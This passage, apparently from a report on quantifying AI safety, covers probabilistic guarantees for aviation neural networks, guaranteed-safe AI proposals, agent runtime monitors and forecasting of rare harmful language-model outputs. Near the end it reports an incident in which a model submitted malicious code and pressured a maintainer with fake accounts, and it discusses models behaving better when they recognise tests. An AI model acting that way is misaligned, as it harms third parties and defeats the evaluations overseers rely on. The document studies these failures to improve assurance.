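ε = √( (8/n) × (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ).

Suppose d is one million, a modest value for a network with millions of weights. With a million training images, ε is 3.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 1.3 trillion images.

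Newer bounds rely on the fact that engineers can often compress a trained network without changing its answers much. They are no longer empty but still very loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% for a network whose measured accuracy was 65%. They suggest using such bounds to spot networks that are too complex for their data, and getting the performance guarantee from a large test set.

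Their example is a network that estimates six quantities describing where the runway lies in the image, along with its uncertainty about each. They divide each error by the stated uncertainty and assume that these scaled errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation below 5. With a million independent test images, the true average of each scaled error is then within about 0.029 of the measured average. They calculate similar limits for the spread, and all the limits hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷.

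That δ is impressive, but the guarantee covers only the average and spread of the errors, and it is large errors that endanger a landing. For the horizontal position of the runway's vanishing point, the guarantee allows an average of up to 0.313 and a standard deviation of up to 0.739. If the errors are exactly normal, one larger than 5 units occurs in about one image in ten billion. Without that assumption, a million images with no such error show only that the rate is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence, a bound more than 100,000 times higher than the rate under the normal assumption. At six images a second, a rate that high would mean one large error about every three hours. Nearly all of the apparent safety therefore comes from assuming a normal distribution, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors departed from it mainly at the extremes.

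They didn't have a million test images either. For illustration, they took the averages from a smaller dataset they had also used during development, and left out one runway on which the network was consistently wrong. They estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. If an approach lasts three minutes, that is only 920 approaches. Images from the same approach are not independent, so the evidence about unfamiliar runways is closer to 920 trials than to a million.

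### What authorities ask for now

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says developers will have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, keep the datasets independent and monitor performance in service. The system must not keep learning in operation. EASA will also initially limit how critical a function AI can perform.

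In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to advanced automation, where a human need not be present, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period closed in August.

None of this has produced a number for the learned component. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model performs at "an appropriate level" and generalises beyond its training data, but it gives no value for ε or δ. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. It has also sponsored research on generalisation guarantees and, with Collins Aerospace, on using formal proofs.

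The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, is years late. Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft makers, formed the joint committee responsible for it in 2019, and the committee grew to more than 500 members. In 2021 it published a list of ways existing standards do not suit machine learning. The new standard is a process standard like DO-178C, so it is meant to specify what developers must do and document, not the failure rate they must reach.

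The FAA has no certification rule specific to machine learning. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency proposed to begin with low-risk uses, to separate systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and to rely on industry standards where possible. The roadmap sets no values for ε or δ. The study by Balduzzi and colleagues is explicitly not FAA policy.

Authorities also leave out a number for conventional software, but the 10⁻⁹ limit still applies to the aircraft. An applicant therefore has to explain how an aircraft that includes a network with a far weaker guarantee can meet that limit.

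### A conventional backup

The usual answer is to limit what the network can do by pairing its monitor with a simpler, conventionally certified system that can take over from the network. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes an early example without machine learning, the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older, proven control laws of the 747.

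The hazard analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues shows how much a backup can change the requirements. If the aircraft lands itself, an undetected guidance error could make it fly into the ground, which is catastrophic. If another system detects the error and can abort the landing or use a different method, they classify the error as minor. The guidance function needs level A in a fully autonomous landing, but only level C if it advises a pilot.

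Suppose the network fails r times per flight hour, and the monitor and backup fail to correct a failure with probability q. The rate of catastrophes is then rq. A test of 30,000 hours without a network failure supports r ≤ 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, so q must be at most 10⁻⁵ to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per flight hour. Both requirements are far more realistic than requiring 10⁻⁹ of the network alone. But if the bound on r is wrong and r is really 10⁻², the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. If engineers can prove that the backup keeps the aircraft safe whatever the network does, r no longer affects safety, only how often the backup interrupts the flight.

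As with the camera and radar in heavy rain, q has to apply to the situations where the network fails, not to average conditions. The network and its backup can also fail together if they share data. On one of Daedalean's test flights, the guidance was slightly wrong because of an error in an ordinary runway database, and a backup that used the same database would have repeated the error.

Adding a backup means losing some of the learned component's function, because the backup must take over while it can still recover the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 4 metres per second, the monitor takes two seconds to react, and the backup can pull up at 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft loses 8 metres before the backup acts and another 4 while it levels off. If the guidance has led the aircraft away from the runway, the monitor has to start reacting at least 12 metres above the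 ground. Uncertainty about height adds to this margin, and a monitor that triggers more readily will abort more good landings.

The backup also adds weight, since it needs its own sensors, computer and power supply. The extra weight matters most on small aircraft and drones, which have little payload to spare. Developers must still certify the backup and the monitor to a high level, so they pay for the network on top of the conventional system.

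The restriction on permitted uses may reduce the system's usefulness the most. A camera-based landing system is most useful at airfields that have no radio landing beam. If its backup needs that beam, operators can use the camera only at airfields that have one, where they need it least. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that another landing method exists for autonomous landings. For the advisory version, they assume daylight and good visibility, so the pilot can see the runway and is in effect the backup.

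### Measuring assurance during operation

Researchers at the NASA Research Park in California have tried to give the monitor a number to act on. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023, first presented in 2019) starts with a single network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, much as TaxiNet does. The paper defines an assurance measure as a probability attached to a property that matters for dependability. For this network, the measure is the probability distribution of the error in the estimated distance.

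An aircraft can stray from the centreline even if its neural network is accurate, so Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, extended the method to the whole taxiing system. They calculate the probability that the aircraft's true position is within 2 metres of the centreline, using a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. The model combines the current image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unusual images. It also predicts the position over the next two seconds, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

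In one simulated run, the model estimated a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within the limit. This probability applies to a single moment, so it is not 1 − δ. The system uses such probabilities to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model in conditions that were not used to develop either it or the neural network. One network was trained only on images taken in clear weather. Under an overcast sky, it detected 1% of the cases where the aircraft was more than 2 metres off. The model detected 99% of them, but it also gave false alarms in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within that limit. On a clear day shortly before noon, the model detected 80% of the violations and the network 20%. These results come from a simulator. The model was itself trained on about 37,000 images, so it needs assurance of its own.

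### Who chooses δ and who bears the loss

The taxiing system rejects the claim that the aircraft is within the limit when the model's estimated probability of a violation is 30% or more. Asaadi and colleagues set this threshold using the engineering judgement of their industrial partner, who wanted to keep the aircraft on the runway without making it stop too often.

Such a threshold implies how much worse it is to miss a necessary stop than to stop needlessly. Let C be the loss from a needless stop and L the loss from failing to stop when the aircraft is outside the limit. If the aircraft is outside the limit with probability p, stopping is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)C. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore right if L is about 2.3 times C. That may be reasonable for a deviation of 2 metres, which is not yet an accident. If L were 1,000 times C, the aircraft should stop at a probability of 0.1%.

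Regulators chose 10⁻⁹ openly, on the basis of accident records, but no authority has set a δ in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues chose 10⁻⁷ themselves for their example. In practice, an applicant will propose a figure or an argument, and the authority will decide whether it is good enough.

The choice matters because the two parameters lead to different kinds of loss. If a certified failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is correct, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one accident from this cause in about 330 years. If the certification data were misleading and the true rate is 10⁻⁶, the fleet would have three a year. The error affects every aircraft of the type at once, so an insurer can't spread the risk across the fleet.

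In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a fault in the plane's conventional flight-control software. This mistake contributed to two crashes within five months that killed 346 people, after which authorities grounded the whole fleet.

Passengers and people on the ground bear the physical harm but have no part in choosing δ. On international flights covered by the Montreal Convention, airlines must compensate passengers up to a fixed limit even when the airline is not at fault. The airline can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The certifying authority may pay nothing. In the 1984 *Varig Airlines* case, the US Supreme Court held that crash victims could not sue the federal government for negligence in certifying an aircraft. Potential liability gives a manufacturer a financial reason to want a small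 δ, but the manufacturer also pays for the extra testing this requires and gains from earlier approval.

An authority can limit the loss by approving a small fleet first. If only ten of the 1,000 aircraft fly in the first year and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the expected number of accidents that year is 0.03 instead of 3. But if the ten aircraft fly their 30,000 hours without an accident, that record supports only the claim that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, so the authority would probably not discover the mistake before the other 990 aircraft entered service.

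## General-purpose AI: proposals for guaranteed safety and what can be shown for language models

An aviation authority can require a manufacturer to define the conditions in which a network will operate, but nobody can define them for a large language model, a network trained to continue text. The same model may draft a contract, answer a medical question or write software. As an agent, it also takes actions, such as running programs or sending emails. Whether an output is harmful often depends on who receives it and what they do next. A certifier therefore has neither an operational distribution nor a full definition of failure.

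### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees for such systems anyway. It has three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces evidence that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

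Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA to order) that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model would describe how the machine turns a command into a molecule. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because the specification needs a definition of harm and the world model has to predict what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simpler stand-in for harm may no longer match actual harm once a capable AI optimises for it.

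The proposal allows evidence of different strengths. A proof that the AI always meets the specification is a deterministic guarantee, and a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is a probabilistic one. The proposal also accepts an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computing time. If the speed of convergence is unknown, this is weaker than a chance constraint, because the estimate has no ε or δ when someone has to decide. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Level 8 requires a known rate of convergence, so a level 8 verifier that uses random sampling would typically give a chance constraint.

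Proponents of guaranteed safety consider testing alone inadequate. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even in simple cases, a test record can support a weaker claim than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. By the failure-free formula, the confidence in that claim is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the same record shows only that the rate is below about one in 334,000 miles.

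A proof also depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose a proof shows that an AI stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the AI then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an η of about 0.00001. Allowing for model error therefore makes the guarantee probabilistic, and if engineers estimate η from data, it becomes a chance constraint.

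People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and requiring the verifier to check every possibility. This removes the need to estimate how often people take each action, but a long list makes the system very cautious.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

Critics of the proposal argued in 2024 that no adequate model of the physical world exists. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and the real system may differ from it. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance rover's lander before it reached Mars in 2021, but their proof covered faults in the code, not the landing. The gap between model and reality is wider in biology. One of the most detailed cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a stripped-down bacterium's life, whereas predicting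 what a new virus does to people could require simulating a human body over years.

The critics also argued that a failure rate calculated from an imperfect model is an estimate, not a guarantee, and that estimates are of little use against the worst threats. Nobody would accept a DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen in 1% of attempts. Even a correct proof describes only a design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check that the system at the other end matches that design.

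Defenders replied that they meant to prove much narrower properties. For example, a synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety authority. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine checks signatures and that nobody can bypass the check. They would design systems to be provable instead of trying to prove arbitrary systems safe. The defenders also pointed out that the proposal allows bounds on probability and does not require zero risk.

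The best argument in the proposals for guaranteed safety concerns attackers. Test statistics limit the failure rate only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test, and an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail. If a model fails on one prompt in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. But an attacker who discovers a failing prompt can make the model fail every time.

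The objection about world models still applies to broad promises, such as a promise that a chatbot will be harmless. The signature check avoids the problem only because it leaves the authority to decide which sequences are dangerous. The objection about estimates is too sweeping, because a probability bound is a guarantee if its model is correct, and it is useful wherever people can tolerate occasional failures. But the critics are right that someone has to estimate the error in the model, just as He and colleagues must for driverless cars.

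The argument about attackers also holds, and it is a stronger objection to chance constraints than to proofs. But an attacker can get around a proof by doing something its model leaves out, such as tampering with the synthesiser's hardware. A proof protects against attackers only if its model includes everything they can do, which is most realistic for software.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

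The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple led it at first. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that stands between the AI and the world.

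In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA would more likely than not have funded none of the applicants.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose connections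 once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet.

ARIA has therefore moved from putting guarantees around powerful AI to using AI to build other things that have guarantees. The programme changed course before it could test gatekeepers at scale, so the change doesn't show that they are impossible. Even the original plan did not depend on proving a language model safe. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to check each output without examining how the model produced it, which avoids the difficulty of verifying very large networks.

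Later applications may include physical systems in which engineers would certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together as one system. Aircraft designers use the same arrangement to limit what a neural network can do.

### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less human work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs, in a project with the company Theorem. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

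Such proofs can be useful even against attackers. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

AI can do this work because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A small, trusted program checks every step, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable. ARIA also notes that an AI can write code that passes a set of tests and is still wrong, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The critics of 2024 also expected AI to help write proofs, but they doubted that it would help in time with the earlier work of modelling the world and specifying what is safe.

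Making proofs easier to produce does not provide a specification of what to prove. Many security properties already have one, because a property such as "never reads outside its own memory" means the same thing for every program. Even then, a guarantee holds only within its scope. One of Anthropic's examples covers single-threaded test programs built from a library, on inputs up to a set size, so it guarantees nothing about longer inputs. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

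The learned part of a system usually has no such specification. Suppose a language model answers a company's emails. Engineers could prove that the surrounding software sends messages only to approved addresses, whatever the model writes, but not that the messages are true or that none of them persuades a customer to do something dangerous. The proof limits the damage the model can do, but the company has to rely on statistics to assess the content of the messages.

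### Forecasting rare harmful answers

A language model usually samples its words at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The failure rate is therefore an average over both queries and answers.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 random queries and sees no harmful answer. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. But the most widely used models answer billions of queries a day, and a 0.3% failure rate would mean three million harmful answers per billion. Testing enough queries to rule this out would be very expensive.

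Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query. Instead of recording whether one answer was harmful, they measure the probability p that the query produces a harmful answer. They then extrapolate:

1. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
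3. Extend the line to find the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Extreme value theory, which researchers also use to extrapolate from near misses on the road, suggests that the far tail of many distributions follows such a line. Along this line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the table's invented example, that factor is two.

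| Number of queries | Probability of harm from the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that 100,000 queries probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in ten.

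Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

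The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller and more realistic experiment, in which Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. They also did well at predicting how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what a model does as an agent.

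These forecasts come without an interval or a confidence parameter, so they are not chance constraints. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not extrapolate beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extrapolation. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would require generating a billion queries.

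*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also combines estimates for single queries with extreme value theory. If a share F of queries have a risk no higher than some limit, the probability that at least one of n queries has a higher risk is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 100,000 has a risk above the limit, the probability of at least one such query in 100,000 is 63%. This is again a forecast, and the formula is valid only if the queries are independent.

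### An error bound for agents

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, do provide an ε and a δ. Their runtime monitor is meant for agents, and it works much like the table that replaced the camera and network of the taxiing aircraft. For a household robot, engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. They record many runs and count how often each combination of facts leads to each other one. From the resulting Markov chain, a model checker calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe, and the monitor intervenes when this falls below a threshold. With enough runs, the guarantee is

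P( |estimated − true probability of staying safe| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε limits the error in the estimate, not the failure rate. With ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the monitor may let the robot continue when the true probability of staying safe is only 0.8.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. A weaker version of the guarantee, which they use for a driving system, requires 185 to 1,016. Their experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario. With 30 runs, the simplest formula, which gives the figure of 185, would support an ε of only about 0.25. The experiments therefore measure how useful the monitor is but do not certify it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

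The table shows their results for a simulated household agent controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Response when the monitor intervenes | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but the agent then completes less than a fifth as many tasks. A warning reduces availability much less but leaves about five times as many unsafe runs as stopping does.

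Even with enough data, the guarantee would rely on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. A language model's next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far. If a user tells the robot that the stove's switch is broken, the robot may behave differently from then on, even though none of the recorded facts have changed. Wang and colleagues note that their bound does not cover errors from leaving out such information.

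### Why independent samples are hardest to get here

All these methods need data that resemble actual use. Language models violate this requirement in more ways than cars or aircraft do, because users adapt to the model. A user who is refused rewrites the request and tries again, so each query depends on the previous answer. When a wording works and its author posts it online, a query that never occurred in testing may arrive thousands of times a day, and the operational distribution then depends on the model's weaknesses.

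Agents act in long sequences, and each action changes the files, messages and web pages they see next. A task with 1,000 actions therefore counts as one trial, not 1,000. To support an error bound of 0.001 with 95% confidence, the 2,995 failure-free trials would have to be complete tasks, drawn at random from those that users will assign. Developers cannot know that mix of tasks in advance, because people find new uses for more capable models.

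Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examined a cybersecurity test from July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

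We can calculate how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the others it fails at the same rate q as in actual use. The measured failure rate is then (1 − r)q, so a certified bound of ε on the tests shows only that

q ≤ ε / (1 − r).

If the model recognises 99% of its tests, the real failure rate can be as high as 10% when the certified rate is 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests place no limit on q. Running more tests makes δ smaller but does not reduce the factor by which the real rate can exceed the certified one. Estimating r is also difficult, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

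Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from past conversations, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They can also keep measuring after release. Those measurements come from the distribution of actual use, at least for the present, but users are by then exposed to whatever the earlier tests missed.

### What frontier-AI laws require

Neither of the two best-known laws on the most capable AI models sets a maximum failure rate or a confidence level. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. It defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such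 as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but lets developers decide how to assess the probability.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the three main bills in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. These measures rely on officials to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

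The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, which has to be done before anyone can choose an ε. Others include the need for independent verification of safety claims and for safety evidence before release.

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to limit how many harmful events of a given size may occur per year, as in other safety-critical industries. Writing such a limit into law would be easier than showing that a model meets it. If ten companies each ran a model for a year without a catastrophe, that record would support a limit of about 0.3 catastrophes per model per year at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one catastrophe per model per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, summed across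 all models, and the evidence would count only if the models and their uses stayed the same throughout.
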